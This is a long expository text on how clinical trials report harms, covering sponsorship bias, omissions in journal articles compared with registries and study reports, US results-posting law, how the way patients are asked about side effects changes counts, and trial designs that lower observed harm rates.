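Some recent trials of psilocybin, the hallucinogen in magic mushrooms, have reported harms more fully. In *Reporting of side-effects in clinical trials of psilocybin-assisted psychotherapy for psychiatric conditions*, Marinis, Clarke and colleagues (2025) rated 24 trials on a 21-point version of the 2004 recommendations. The median trial met half of the points, much the same as in earlier reviews of antidepressants and esketamine. But six trials, all from 2020 or later, scored 17 or more, and one of them met all 21 points. Marinis and colleagues suggest that the updated guidance may have helped, and so may criticism of the early trials, which led some researchers to design better ones. The review covers too few trials to separate the two effects.

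Scores also depend on which documents the raters read. Marinis and colleagues rated five of nine randomised trials as high quality. Borgogna, Owen and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental efficacy systematic review and meta-analysis of psilocybin-for-depression RCTs*, also applied a 21-item checklist to nine randomised trials but rated only two as high. The two sets of trials were not identical, which may explain part of the gap. Borgogna and colleagues also ignored online supplements, whereas Marinis and colleagues excluded a trial because they could not obtain its supplement.

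### Sponsorship and the reporting of harms

Trials often report harms poorly even where no drug company has anything at stake. Among the 33 trial reports surveyed in *Dog-assisted interventions for children and adults with mental health or neurodevelopmental conditions*, only four covered harms adequately, the worst result for any item on the main CONSORT checklist. Harms were also among the three worst-reported items in 400 abstracts of dental trials, according to *Completeness of reporting in abstracts of randomized controlled trials in dental medicine*.

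In surveys that compare trials by funder, those with company money have often reported harms at least as well as the rest. In *Quality of adverse event reporting in phase III randomized controlled trials*, which covers breast and colorectal cancer, the abstracts of trials with company or mixed funding scored significantly higher than those of trials run by nonprofit groups. An earlier study of epilepsy drugs had found the same pattern. A possible explanation is that detailed data on adverse events cost money to collect, and companies may also have stricter guidelines on collecting them. *Adverse Events Reporting Quality of Randomized Controlled Trials of COVID-19 Vaccine* found no significant link between funding and reporting scores. The survey of nose surgery also found none, but only three of its 58 trials had industry funding, so it was very unlikely to detect one.

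Golder and Loke (2008), in *Is there evidence for biased reporting of published adverse effects data*, reviewed six studies that compared industry-funded research with other research. They looked at the data on harms separately from what authors concluded from them. Evidence of bias in the data was mixed. In a survey of 370 trials, those with industry sponsors reported adverse effects more completely, but for two particular products, the manufacturers' own studies found smaller harms than other studies did. Four of the six studies found that authors with industry funding were more likely to conclude that a drug was safe, even when their own results showed a significant increase in adverse effects.

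One of the studies they reviewed shows how sponsorship can affect results without anyone misreporting them. *Adverse effects of inhaled corticosteroids in funded and nonfunded studies* (2007) compares 275 manufacturer-funded studies of these asthma drugs with 229 that had no industry funding. The manufacturer-funded studies found significant adverse effects about half as often (34.5% against 65.1%). After the researchers adjusted for design features such as dose, the ratio of the two rates rose from 0.53 to 0.94, and the difference was no longer significant.

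Golder and Loke treated the design features as confounding factors, and concluded that industry funding may not be a major threat to the raw data. Treating them this way is reasonable if the question is whether companies honestly report what their studies find. But a sponsor usually chooses the dose and the comparison, so adjusting for them may remove the route by which sponsorship affects the results. A company could have good reasons for its choice, for example if patients normally take the lower dose, but someone who takes a higher dose still learns little from the reassuring result.

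Among the asthma studies that found a significant increase in adverse effects, authors with manufacturer funding called the drug safe 3.68 times as often as authors without it, a difference in wording that study design cannot explain.

*Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials* (2003) found a similar gap in 370 trials from Cochrane reviews. Authors recommended the new drug as the treatment of choice in 16% of trials with nonprofit funding and 51% of trials with for-profit funding. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the size of the benefit, adverse events and trial quality, so the measured benefits and harms do not account for it, even if companies tested better drugs.

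The largest body of evidence comes from two versions of a Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. In the earlier version, Lundh, Sismondo and colleagues (2012) calculated that industry-sponsored studies had favourable results on harms 1.87 times as often as other studies (confidence interval 1.54 to 2.27). In the update, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) put the ratio at 1.37 (confidence interval 0.64 to 2.93), based on only four papers, and rated the evidence as very low in quality.

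The update's summary describes harms results in the two kinds of study as "similar". This is the mistake Altman warned about, because the interval includes both no difference and the earlier version's 1.87. The update removed a confident finding of bias without showing that bias is absent.

The finding on conclusions hardly changed in the update. Sponsored studies had favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often as other studies, and their conclusions agreed with their results less often. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on the usual measures of quality and better on blinding. Readers of a sponsored trial should therefore give the tables more weight than the authors' summary, and check which dose and comparison the sponsor chose.

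### What a checklist can and cannot do

All these surveys depend on what authors chose to print. If a sponsor leaves a group of events out of an article without disclosing the omission, a reviewer with a checklist may still give the article full marks. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* warns against using its checklist to assess the quality of a trial, because the checklist does not prescribe correct methods.

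Well-reported trials can still have unreliable data on harms. Marinis and colleagues rated five of the nine randomised psilocybin trials as high quality for reporting, but judged that all nine had a high risk of bias on side effects. People can usually tell whether they have taken a hallucinogen, and this may influence which symptoms they mention, a problem that researchers may be unable to correct even if they report it fully.

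Checklists might improve trials indirectly, because researchers who know they will have to describe how they asked about symptoms may take more care over the questions. The CONSORT group has aligned its wording with SPIRIT, a checklist for trial protocols, which researchers write while they can still change their methods. The surveys examined only the published articles, so they cannot show whether checklists improve the trials themselves.

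A clear report lets readers discount a weak search for harm. Junqueira and colleagues give the example of heparin, a blood thinner that can cause a dangerous clotting reaction 5 to 14 days after treatment starts. In one trial, researchers looked for this reaction on days 1 to 5 after surgery. Reviewers conducting a later systematic review could see from the dates that this was too early and excluded the trial, but they could not find out how many patients had the reaction after day 5.

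## Journal articles compared with registries and internal reports

To count the adverse events left out of a journal article, researchers need a second account of the same trial, such as the sponsor's clinical study report or the trial's entry in a public registry. If the registry lists 20 serious adverse events and the article lists 8, the article omits 12, even if it scores well on a checklist.

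This design also avoids a weakness of comparing company-funded trials with other trials. The two groups differ in their drugs, doses and patients, any of which could explain a difference in harm. Two accounts of one trial describe the same patients, so a difference between them must come from how people selected, analysed and wrote up the data.

Comparing a journal article with the clinical study report can't reveal harms that nobody recorded. Suppose 100 patients in a trial become severely depressed, but staff record only 40 cases. The clinical study report includes all 40, and the article includes 15. The comparison would show that the article omits 25 of the 40 recorded cases, but a reader of both documents still wouldn't know about the other 60 patients. Comparing counts can't reveal that a coder chose a misleading term, which researchers discover only by rereading individual patients'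 narratives. It also can't reveal that a company kept an analysis in its files, as court documents later showed had happened with Vioxx.

### How much the articles leave out

Golder, Loke and colleagues (2016), in *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies*, reviewed 28 studies that compared published with unpublished information, mostly about drugs. In eight of them, researchers matched documents from the same trials and checked each for information on adverse events. A median of 46% of published documents contained this information, compared with 95% of unpublished ones. Some of these studies counted only complete information, so articles outside the 46% may still have mentioned harms.

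Eleven studies compared the number of events in matched published and unpublished documents. The published versions left out between 43% and 100% of adverse events, with a median of 64%. For serious adverse events alone, the share ranged from 2% to 100%. The studies also made 24 comparisons of particular kinds of event, such as deaths, suicides or breathing problems. The unpublished count was higher in 18 of these comparisons. The published count was higher in three, all from the same study.

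These medians may overstate the usual gap. Golder and colleagues point out that researchers who find a large discrepancy are more likely to publish it. Most of the studies also covered a single drug or drug class, and researchers may well have chosen drugs that already worried them.

The missing 64% affected estimates of relative risk less than its size might suggest. Golder and colleagues found 20 meta-analyses whose results could be compared with and without the unpublished data. Adding the data narrowed the confidence interval in 15 of them. In three, an increase in risk became statistically significant, and in one it stopped being significant. The estimates seldom changed direction. Omitting the same share of events from both groups reduces only the precision of the estimate, whether authors leave the events out or staff fail to record them.

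Comparisons of psychiatric drugs show a similar pattern. *Benefits and harms of Risperidone and Paliperidone* compared the clinical study reports of 35 trials of these two antipsychotics with the matching articles. The reports contained 650 serious adverse events, and the articles contained 82. The relative risks from the two sources did not differ significantly, but with only 82 events in the articles, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. For newer antidepressants, the odds of stopping treatment because of adverse events were 2.4 times as high on the drug as on placebo, both in the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews and in the matching articles. But 61 of 97 articles did not mention serious adverse events. Where researchers could compare an article's account of serious events with the review's, the article's was often more favourable to the drug.

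The events left out of journal articles can be concentrated among people who took the drug. *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy* found 13 serious adverse events in registry records and nine in the matching articles. All four missing events happened to people who had taken MDMA. One was a broken collarbone and another the spread of a cancer, but a third was suicidal behaviour, which matters a great deal in a psychiatric treatment. Four events are too few to establish a pattern. Golder and colleagues likewise warn against concluding from 20 meta-analyses that unpublished data rarely matter.

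### The US law on posting results

Many of these comparisons depend on ClinicalTrials.gov, a registry that the US National Institutes of Health opened in 2000. At first, companies had to register only that a trial existed. The drug industry set up its own results website in 2005 but took it down in December 2011. That site had held summaries of 244 completed trials of six antidepressants and antipsychotics. Almost two years later, only 19 of those trials had results on ClinicalTrials.gov, though some companies kept summaries on their own websites.

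The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, a US law passed in 2007, made posting results compulsory for many trials. The requirement to include adverse events took effect on 27 September 2009, according to FDLI Update (2009). The sponsor, or an investigator it designates, must submit two tables. The first lists all serious adverse events, expected or not, by organ system and by group. The second lists other adverse events that affected more than 5% of people in at least one group.

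*FDAAA 801 and the Final Rule*, the registry's guide to the law, lists phase 1 trials, the earliest tests of a drug in people, as exempt. Results of other trials within the agency's remit are generally due 12 months after researchers collect the last data on the main outcome. The original law required results only for approved products. A rule that took effect in January 2017 extended the requirement to unapproved ones, so a company can no longer keep a trial's results off the registry by abandoning the drug. It can still delay them for up to two years while it develops the drug or seeks approval for a new use. Zarin (2016) describes a National Institutes of Health policy that applies the same expectations to every clinical trial the institutes fund, including those the law does not cover.

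### Articles checked against the registry

Riveros, Dechartres and colleagues (2013), in *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov*, drew a random sample of 600 drug trials with posted results and looked for the matching articles. They found none for half of the eligible trials, and could compare the registry record with an article for 202 trials.

The registry records were more complete than the articles, and the gap was much wider for harms than for benefits. Results on the main measure of benefit were complete in 79% of registry records and 69% of articles. For serious adverse events, where complete reporting required only a count for each group, the figures were 99% and 63%. For adverse events in general, they were 73% and 45%. Twenty-nine articles reported only the adverse events that differed significantly between groups, which the 2004 guidance on harms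 had listed as a bad practice.

Articles on company-funded trials reported adverse events completely 50% of the time, compared with only 5% for articles on academic trials, so commercial interest can't be the whole explanation. There were just 20 academic trials, but 75% of their registry records were complete, so the investigators generally had the data and left them out of the article.

Some articles might have omitted serious adverse events because there were none. To exclude such cases, *Comparison of serious adverse events posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Tang, Ravaud and colleagues, 2015) sampled only trials whose registry records listed at least one such event. It also had 202 matched articles, of which 26 did not mention serious adverse events and four reported that none had occurred. For 12 of these 30 trials, the registry listed more than 10 serious events, and for six it listed more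 than 100.

Another 33 articles gave incomplete information, for example only the events that investigators attributed to the drug. The remaining 139 articles gave a usable count for each group, but in 44 of them the count did not match the registry. Of the 300 trials Tang and colleagues started with, only 33 had an article that gave the same numbers as the registry and described all the types of serious event.

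An earlier study of psychiatric drug trials matched 142 company summaries from the industry's former website with the first full article on each trial. The summaries listed 1,608 serious adverse events among people taking the drugs, and the articles listed 914. The articles omitted 62% of the deaths and 53% of the suicides in the summaries.

The number of serious events was inconsistent in 70 of the 142 pairs. In 18 of these, the two documents covered different periods. One trial of the antipsychotic ziprasidone lasted 60 weeks and had eight serious adverse events, but the article covered only the first eight weeks, when there were none. Such an article can be accurate and still mislead a doctor who prescribes the drug for years. In another 18, the article had narrower criteria for which events to report. In 24, the article lacked complete data. In the remaining 10, the article had the higher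 or more precise count.

### When the article has the higher count

Recent comparisons have found many more cases of this last kind. *Evaluation of consistency in adverse event reporting between trial registry and publications* (Strikić and Pranić, 2026) examined 68 trials of COVID-19 drugs. In 72% of them, the registry and the article had different numbers of descriptions of serious events. The 72% includes trials in which one source grouped events that the other listed separately. The number of patients with a serious adverse event differed in 51% of trials.

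*Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* (Jerčić Martinić-Cezar, Pranić and colleagues, 2026) compared the registry entries of 45 trials related to blood transfusion with their journal articles. The table shows which source had the higher number when the two disagreed. It leaves out COVID-19 trials in which only one source gave a number.

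| What the researchers compared | Registry higher | Article higher |
|---|---|---|
| Serious adverse events (Tang and colleagues) | 31 trials | 13 at most |
| Patients with serious adverse events, COVID-19 | 17 | 8 |
| Patients with serious adverse events, transfusion | 12 | 9 |
| Total serious adverse events, transfusion | 19 | 5 |
| Patients with other adverse events, COVID-19 | 14 | 30 |
| Patients with other adverse events, transfusion | 4 | 9 |

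If the mismatches were all random copying errors, each source should have the higher number about equally often. A split as uneven as 31 to 13 would then occur only about once in a hundred times, so such errors are a poor explanation for the mismatches in serious events in Tang and colleagues' sample. They could explain the 12 to 9 split for patients with serious events in the transfusion trials.

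For other adverse events, the articles usually had the higher number, probably because of the 5% threshold. A sponsor can lawfully leave a rash that affected 3% of patients out of the registry, but the article may still include it. Suppression is an unlikely explanation for these cases, since the events missing from the registry were published in a journal.

Differing definitions can also shift counts in one direction even when nobody has made an error. Some authors count only events that began after treatment started, or only those that an investigator blamed on the drug, and both choices lower the article's number. Others combine serious and other events, and nine of the 45 transfusion articles did not clearly separate the two. Two raters independently judged whether the transfusion articles reported serious adverse events, and their agreement was little better than chance (kappa 0.17,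 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They settled their differences by discussion, but if trained raters struggle to find the serious events, some of the mismatches may reflect unclear writing.

The date of the registry record matters too, because sponsors can update a record after the article appears. Strikić and Pranić used the version current at publication or earlier. Jerčić Martinić-Cezar and colleagues used the final version, so later corrections may explain some of the differences they found.

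In any of these trials, the company may still have deliberately omitted harms. It could have chosen a narrow definition of a harm for the article because that lowers the count, and comparing the numbers would not show whether it chose the definition in good faith.

### Cancer trials with three accounts

Clinical study reports are far longer than registry records, so researchers often treat them as the best available record of a trial. *Reporting of harms in oncological clinical study reports* (Paludan-Müller, Créquit and Boutron, 2021) compared these reports with registries and articles for 42 trials of 13 newer cancer drugs. The European Medicines Agency had published the study reports under a transparency policy. The table gives the number of trials in which two sources disagreed, out of those where both gave a figure.

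| Number compared | Study report and registry | Study report and article | Article and registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a serious adverse event | 15 of 32 | 5 of 13 | 8 of 14 |
| Deaths due to adverse events | 12 of 13 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 4 |
| Patients who stopped because of adverse events | 23 of 26 | 18 of 20 | 11 of 18 |

Paludan-Müller and colleagues checked only whether the numbers were the same, so a difference of one patient counted as much as a difference of fifty. The disagreements are still remarkable, since a sponsor should know how many people left its own trial because of adverse events.

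Some of these numbers depend on judgement. When a patient with advanced cancer dies, someone has to decide whether the cancer or an adverse event was responsible. Only 10 of the 37 available study reports explained in detail how the researchers decided, and none of the registry records or articles did. Two people using the same records could therefore reach different totals.

The study reports were the fullest source on most points. All of them gave the number of patients with at least one serious adverse event, but only half of the articles did. Only nine study reports gave the total number of serious events, whereas the European registry gave it for 17 of its 20 trials with results. Among the three sources that had results for most trials, study reports also took the longest to become public. The median delay after a trial's main completion date was 4.3 years for study reports, 2.9 years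 for ClinicalTrials.gov and 2.2 years for articles. When Paludan-Müller and colleagues wrote, the agency had published no new study reports since December 2018.

The recommendation to use study reports as the main source for reviews of harm, if researchers can get them, is sensible because a longer account gives a reviewer more to check. But when a study report and an article disagree, comparing them doesn't by itself show which is right.

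### What compulsory posting achieved

The registry's clearest advantage is that it includes results from trials that had no journal article. Half of the eligible trials in Riveros and colleagues' sample and 26% of those in Tang and colleagues' sample had posted results but no matching article when the researchers searched. Tang and colleagues also estimated that the median time from the end of a trial to a public count of serious adverse events was 22 months in the registry and 72 months in journals, partly because many articles never gave the count.

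A compulsory field seems to improve the reporting of deaths. The registry had no separate field for deaths from any cause until the 2017 rule. Among the transfusion trials, whose results mostly date from before or shortly after that change, 44% of registry records reported on deaths, compared with 60% of articles. Deaths could be missing from the other records, and where they were present, they were scattered among three parts of the record. By contrast, all 68 COVID-19 records reported on deaths, while 14 of the matching articles did not. *Reporting of the safety from allergic rhinitis trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that all 17 hay fever trials that ended after the rule took effect had the figure in their registry records. The contrast is only suggestive because these are different kinds of trial, but a blank field is harder to overlook than an omission from an article, and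 registry staff review each submission and can ask for corrections.

These comparisons can't measure how many sponsors obeyed the law, because they included only trials that already had results in the registry. Tang and colleagues, citing other studies, describe compliance as low, despite possible fines of up to $10,000 a day and the loss of federal grants. They also cite a study in which emails to those who had missed the deadline significantly increased the posting of results within six months, which suggests that some of the missing results were due to neglect.

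The law seems to have done little to improve how journal articles report harms. The COVID-19 trials began more than a decade after reporting adverse events in the registry became compulsory, and anyone could have checked the articles against the registry. Yet 11 of the 68 articles omitted serious adverse events.

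## Experiments on how patients are asked about side effects

Even a sponsor's full internal report lacks the symptoms that patients never mentioned, and whether they mention one depends partly on how staff ask. Questioning patients in a drug trial is roughly equivalent to elicitation in a test of an AI model. Researchers have measured the effect of questioning by asking similar groups of patients different questions, or by asking the same patients several questions in turn.

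The least active method is to wait for patients to complain. Many trials instead use one open question, such as "How have you felt since your last visit?" A checklist names the symptoms, from half a dozen to more than 250, and a rating scale also records how bad or frequent they are. In a structured interview, a trained interviewer works through set questions and follows up the answers. Cochrane's *Questioning clinical trial participants about their health* explains that trial doctors can also examine patients or test their blood. A blood test can show liver damage before a patient feels ill, and its result doesn't depend on whether the patient remembers a symptom or is embarrassed to report it. But for many harms, such as headaches, no laboratory test exists and the patient is the only source.

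### Three questions for men on placebo

*Better ways to question patients about adverse medical events* (Bent, Padula and Avins, 2006) describes an experiment within a trial of saw palmetto, a herbal remedy for an enlarged prostate. All 214 men unknowingly took a placebo for the first month. The researchers then randomly assigned each man to one of three written questions. *Eliciting adverse effects data from participants in clinical trials* (Allen, Chandler and colleagues, 2018), a Cochrane review of such experiments, gives the wording and the results.

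| Question since the last visit | Men asked | Events | Men with at least one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any "significant medical problem"? | 70 | 11 | 10 (14%) |
| Any medical problem that limited usual activities for more than a day? | 70 | 14 | 9 (13%) |
| Any of these 53 symptoms? | 74 | 238 | 57 (77%) |

The men were assigned to questions at random, so the three groups should have been about equally healthy. Men given the checklist reported roughly 20 times as many events each as men asked the first open question, so the open questions missed most of the symptoms the men had noticed.

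Saw palmetto caused none of the 238 events, since nobody had taken it yet. If the researchers had used the same checklist in a trial with 1,000 patients in each group, they could have expected about 3,200 such events a month in each group even if the drug caused none. A more active method therefore finds more of the harms a drug causes, but also many more complaints unrelated to it.

The question's wording exaggerates the gap somewhat, because a man with a mild headache could correctly report no "significant medical problem". He might have mentioned the headache if asked a more neutral question. It is also unclear whether the men ticked only new symptoms or also ones they had had for years, such as backache.

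### What the Cochrane review found

Allen and colleagues searched for studies up to March 2015 and found 33 that compared ways of asking patients about side effects. In 25 of them, researchers asked the same people in more than one way, and in the other eight they asked separate groups in different ways.

More specific questions nearly always led people to report more events. When researchers gave one group an open question and another a checklist, the share of people reporting at least one event was 12 to 64 percentage points lower with the open question. (The review's abstract calls these figures risk ratios, but its tables show they are differences. The ratios implied by the counts range from about 0.17 to 0.87.) People have many symptoms to report even outside trials. When Ciccolunghi (1975) surveyed employees of a Swiss research company, 36% to 41% wrote down a symptom on a blank form,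 but 89% ticked at least one on a list of 38.

Timing can matter as much as wording. In a study by De Vries (2014), diabetes patients kept a daily diary of side effects and then filled in a checklist. A checklist covering the previous three months picked up only 41% of the specific side effects in the diaries.

Checklists pick up some severe symptoms that patients leave out when asked an open question. In Rabkin's 1992 study of psychiatric patients, 61% of the events rated severe or very severe came from the checklist. In Sheftell's 2004 survey of 415 people with migraine, 31 rated a side effect as severe on a checklist after failing to mention it moments earlier. Some researchers have argued that checklists mostly add trivial complaints, and six of the ten studies that asked the same people both kinds of question and compared severity found that the events mentioned in answer to the open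 question were more severe or bothersome.

The review could not settle whether active or passive methods are better at detecting a difference between a drug and its comparison, the question that matters most for a null harm result. The studies had conflicting results and were too varied to combine. Few clearly counted only new or worsening symptoms. When the same patients answered two questions, the first could influence their answer to the second. No study had an independent record of what patients had experienced, so nobody could check which ticks on a symptom list were accurate.

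### Why patients stay silent

In *How experiences become data* (2013), Allen, Mushi and colleagues investigated why patients leave symptoms unreported. They worked within two trials of a malaria drug, with 18 volunteers in South Africa and 80 patients in Tanzania. Many people in the trials were on HIV treatment. Staff asked a general question about health, then went through a checklist. Participants reported 29 adverse events in response to the general question and another 21 in response to the checklist.

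The researchers then interviewed 27 of the people who had given more information in response to the checklist, for one to two hours each. The interviews uncovered 19 more items of medical history and 13 more medicines, but only one more adverse event, so almost all the additional adverse events came from the checklist. Trial staff rated all the additional events as mild and unlikely to be due to the drug, but neither trial had a placebo group to check that judgement against.

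The interviews were more useful for explaining why participants had not reported problems. Many had forgotten them. Others had stopped regarding a problem as illness, and one woman did not mention that she was blind in one eye until someone asked specifically. Several believed that the doctors would learn everything from their blood tests. In Tanzania, patients tended to name their main complaint and leave the doctor to ask about the rest.

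The South African volunteers stayed on a ward together and wanted the trial to succeed. One worried that reporting weakness after a tablet would give the researchers "the wrong impression". Another described how people compared symptoms in the morning: "Guys I am feeling this, is anyone feeling it?" If nobody else was, the person might decide the drug was not responsible. This habit would hide rare harms in particular, since a volunteer with a rare reaction is unlikely to find anyone else on the ward who has it. Investigators make the same guess about cause when they judge an event unrelated, but the volunteers made it before anyone had recorded the event.

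Two South African participants reported poor memory and a history of sexual problems only in the interviews. The checklist included neither condition, and both participants had thought them irrelevant to the trial.

### Antidepressants and sexual side effects

Embarrassment makes sexual problems especially easy to miss. According to *Prevalence of Sexual Dysfunction Among Newer Antidepressants* (2002), product labels based on spontaneous reports listed rates below 15%, while researchers who asked patients directly had found rates of up to 70%.

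*Incidence of Sexual Side Effects in Refractory Depression* (2005) compares open and direct questions in the same 119 patients. All were taking citalopram or paroxetine, which are SSRIs, the most widely used class of antidepressants. In answer to an open question, 6% reported a sexual problem, compared with 41% when asked directly. Two women and five men reported a problem in answer to the open question, and 29 women and 20 men did when asked directly, so a trial that relied on open questions would have missed almost all the cases among women.

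Part of this gap may again come from the wording. Allen and colleagues give the open question as something like "Have you felt different in any way since you started the new treatment?" Patients took the new treatment, a second drug or a placebo, on top of their SSRI, so a patient whose problem had begun months earlier could truthfully say no.

Other studies found a similar gap, however. *SSRI-induced sexual dysfunction* (1997) covers 344 patients who had normal sexual function before treatment. Of these, 14% reported a problem spontaneously and 58% did when doctors asked. *Incidence of Sexual Dysfunction Associated With Antidepressant Agents* (Montejo, Llorca and colleagues, 2001) used a questionnaire with 1,022 outpatients and found a problem in 59%. Only about a fifth of those affected had told their doctor unprompted. Across the three studies, passive methods found 14% to 24% of the cases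 that direct questions found, which is less than the 30% in the invented trials used above to show how missed events reduce statistical power.

The higher figures partly reflect depression itself, which reduces sexual interest. Montejo and colleagues cite estimates that 40% of men and 50% of women with major depression have problems with desire or arousal in the month before diagnosis. Comparing drugs helps separate the effects of depression from those of the drugs. With the same questionnaire, they found rates of 58% to 73% on SSRIs and the related drug venlafaxine, but only 4% on moclobemide and 8% on nefazodone. If the questions alone had produced the complaints, patients on every drug should have reported them about equally often.

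That comparison has weaknesses too. Doctors and patients knew which drug each patient was taking, and some of the groups were small (26 patients took moclobemide). The entry criteria also included sexual dysfunction within two months of starting treatment. The researchers can't have applied this to everyone, since 41% had no dysfunction, but if they applied it to some, it may have inflated the rates. They presented the study at a symposium paid for by Bristol-Myers Squibb, which sold nefazodone. The company had good reason to want doctors to ask about sexual dysfunction, since its drug seemed not to cause it.

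*Prevalence of Sexual Dysfunction Among Newer Antidepressants* reports a much larger survey, of about 6,300 patients, which found a smaller difference. The rate of sexual dysfunction, measured by questionnaire, was 36% to 43% on SSRIs and some similar drugs, 28% on nefazodone and 22% to 25% on bupropion. If bupropion has little sexual effect, more than half of the problems on SSRIs might have occurred anyway. But doctors may have chosen bupropion for patients who already had sexual problems, which would make SSRIs look better than they are.

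Together, these studies turned an apparently uncommon side effect into one of the most common, though its true size remains uncertain.

### When asking more helps

In a hypothetical trial with 300 patients in each group, the drug raises the share who get dizzy from 4% to 10%. Investigators find a third of the cases in each group with an open question and all of them with a direct question. As in Bent's experiment, 77% of patients on placebo tick at least one of 53 symptoms on a checklist.

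| What staff ask and researchers count | Placebo | Drug | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question, patients who mention dizziness | 4 | 10 | 37% |
| Direct question about dizziness | 12 | 30 | 83% |
| Checklist, dizziness only, with a Bonferroni correction for 53 symptoms | 12 | 30 | 34% |
| Checklist, patients with any symptom | 231 | 235 | 7% |

The direct question more than doubles the statistical power. The checklist finds the same cases of dizziness, but the researchers lose the advantage if they test all 53 symptoms and correct for multiple comparisons. If they only count how many patients had "any adverse event", the drug's effect almost disappears, because most of the people it makes dizzy have already ticked another symptom.

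For fairly uncommon events, power depends roughly on the difference between the two counts divided by the square root of their total. More active asking therefore increases power if it raises the difference by a larger factor than the square root of the total. The direct question triples both the difference (from 6 to 18) and the total (from 14 to 42). The square root of the total grows by a factor of only about 1.7, so the trial gains power.

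Asking directly about a symptom can also make a drug's effect harder to detect, if the symptom is common and the drug causes mainly severe cases. This can happen with fatigue, and muscle pain in people taking statins raises a similar problem. Suppose a trial has 300 people in each group, the drug raises severe fatigue from 2% to 6%, and 30% of people on placebo feel tired to some degree. If patients mention only severe fatigue unprompted, an open question yields 6 cases on placebo and 18 on the drug, with 71% power to detect the difference. A yes-or-no question about tiredness yields about 90 and 98, with 11% power. Researchers can address this by asking directly, recording how severe the fatigue is, and comparing the severe cases separately.

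Trials in the Cochrane review show both effects. In Nicholls's 1980 trial of two blood pressure drugs, patients volunteered an average of 1.6 symptoms on labetalol and 1.5 on propranolol. On a questionnaire, they reported 5.4 and 3.6, a significant difference that the open method had not shown. In Barrowman's 1970 experiment, medical students received either pentagastrin, which stimulates stomach acid, or salt water. When asked an open question, they reported an average of 2.1 symptoms on the drug and none on salt water. When asked direct questions, they reported 3.2 and 1, about one more in each group, which left the difference almost unchanged.

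Wernicke, Faries and colleagues (2005) compared open questions with checklists across three placebo-controlled trials with 653 patients. For 22 of 29 symptoms, the ratio of drug to placebo rates was higher with open questions, although most of these differences between methods were not individually significant. But nine symptoms differed significantly between drug and placebo with checklists, and only five with open questions. The checklists picked up more background complaints, which lowered the ratios, but the extra cases increased statistical power.

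A sponsor could therefore find no difference between groups either by asking too little or by asking about everything and publishing only the total. The statement "the proportion of patients with any adverse event was similar" is weak reassurance, however carefully staff asked.

### Targeted questions and long lists

If researchers already suspect a harm, a few questions about it usually work better than a long general list. Researchers can name the harm before the trial, so they have one main comparison to make instead of dozens. They can also define what counts as a case, including its severity and timing. A few questions take little time, so staff can ask them at every visit, while patients still remember their symptoms.

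Brent's 2009 trial of treatments for depressed adolescents shows how much the method of asking can change the recorded rate of harm. Some antidepressants were already suspected of causing suicidal behaviour. Partway through the trial, the researchers switched from spontaneous reports of self-harm to a weekly rating scale. Suicidal events were recorded in 8.8% of patients under the old method and 20.9% under the new one, and self-injury without suicidal intent in 2.2% under the old method and 17.6% under the new one. Staff also learned of events sooner with the scale. The rate of serious events did not differ significantly, so the additional events recorded with the scale were mainly less serious. The researchers did not assign the methods at random, so the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways.

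In 1987, Monteiro reported a trial of clomipramine for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Whichever method the researchers used, they found sexual problems only among patients on the drug, so each additional case made the harm clearer. But a questionnaire that asked about sexual function missed 36% of the patients who described a drug-related problem in a structured interview. Some were secretly reducing their dose to cope with the problem.

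Targeted questions are not always better than open ones at detecting differences between drugs. Hermans (1994) compared two blood pressure drugs using an open question and a list of six expected side effects, including swollen ankles. The difference in swollen ankles between the drugs was significant with the open question but not with the list. With 205 patients, that contrast could be due to chance, or the list may have picked up mild swelling that had little to do with either drug.

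A bigger drawback of targeted questions is that they only cover harms staff have thought of. Greenhill (2004) asked the families of 59 children on psychiatric drugs three sets of questions in turn. Three general questions produced 48 events. Eighteen questions about known effects of the drugs added 16, of which 75% were moderate or severe. A review of the whole body added 129, of which only 37% were moderate or severe. By that measure, the targeted questions were more efficient, but the full review also produced 19 of the 37 events that clinicians considered clinically relevant. Most of the clinicians still thought the full review took too long.

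Lists can also discourage patients from mentioning unlisted side effects. Huskisson (1974) compared an open question with a list of 21 possible side effects in patients with arthritis. Those who went through the list reported the listed effects more often but other effects less often. Trials can limit this by asking the open question before the targeted ones.

Allen and colleagues suggest that detailed questioning may matter most early in a drug's development, before anyone knows what to look for. They note that the US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers argue for collecting only serious adverse events in some later trials. This saves time and removes a lot of noise. But such a trial would record almost none of the sexual side effects of antidepressants, because they rarely put anyone in hospital.

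## Trial designs that lower the observed rate of harm

A trial can only record harms that happen to its participants while staff are following them. The sponsor usually decides who takes part, how long the trial lasts, what dose participants take and what the comparison group gets. Each of these choices can lower the recorded rate of harm, even if staff notice and report every event.

### Who gets into the trial

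Many trials exclude frail people, people with other serious illnesses and people who have reacted badly to similar drugs. This avoids adverse events that have nothing to do with the drug, but it also leaves out many of the people the drug is most likely to hurt.

*Observed and expected serious adverse event rates in randomised clinical trials* compares serious adverse events in trials of a common class of blood pressure drugs with hospital admissions and deaths among ordinary patients taking the same drugs. After adjusting for age and sex, the admissions and deaths were more than four times as frequent as the serious adverse events. The gap was about as wide in trials designed for older people, so enrolling older patients does not by itself bring in frail ones. Incomplete recording in the trials may explain part of the gap. If a drug raises everyone's risk by the same proportion, a trial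 of unusually healthy people can still estimate the relative risk correctly, but it will greatly understate how many extra patients are harmed in ordinary use.

Exclusions can also remove most of the evidence on a particular harm. *Opioids for Chronic Noncancer Pain* (Busse, Wang and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 96 trials. Sixty-nine excluded people with a current or past substance use disorder, and 45 excluded people who had a mental illness or took psychiatric drugs. Yet more than half of the opioids that US doctors prescribe go to patients with a mental health diagnosis. No trial reported how many participants became addicted, and only two reported on accidental overdoses.

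### What a run-in can remove

Exclusion criteria can keep out only people whom doctors already know to be at risk. A run-in period can identify some of the other people at risk by giving participants the drug and seeing how they react. Collister found run-ins in 48 of 262 reports of drug trials for chronic diseases, published in four leading journals between 2011 and 2016.

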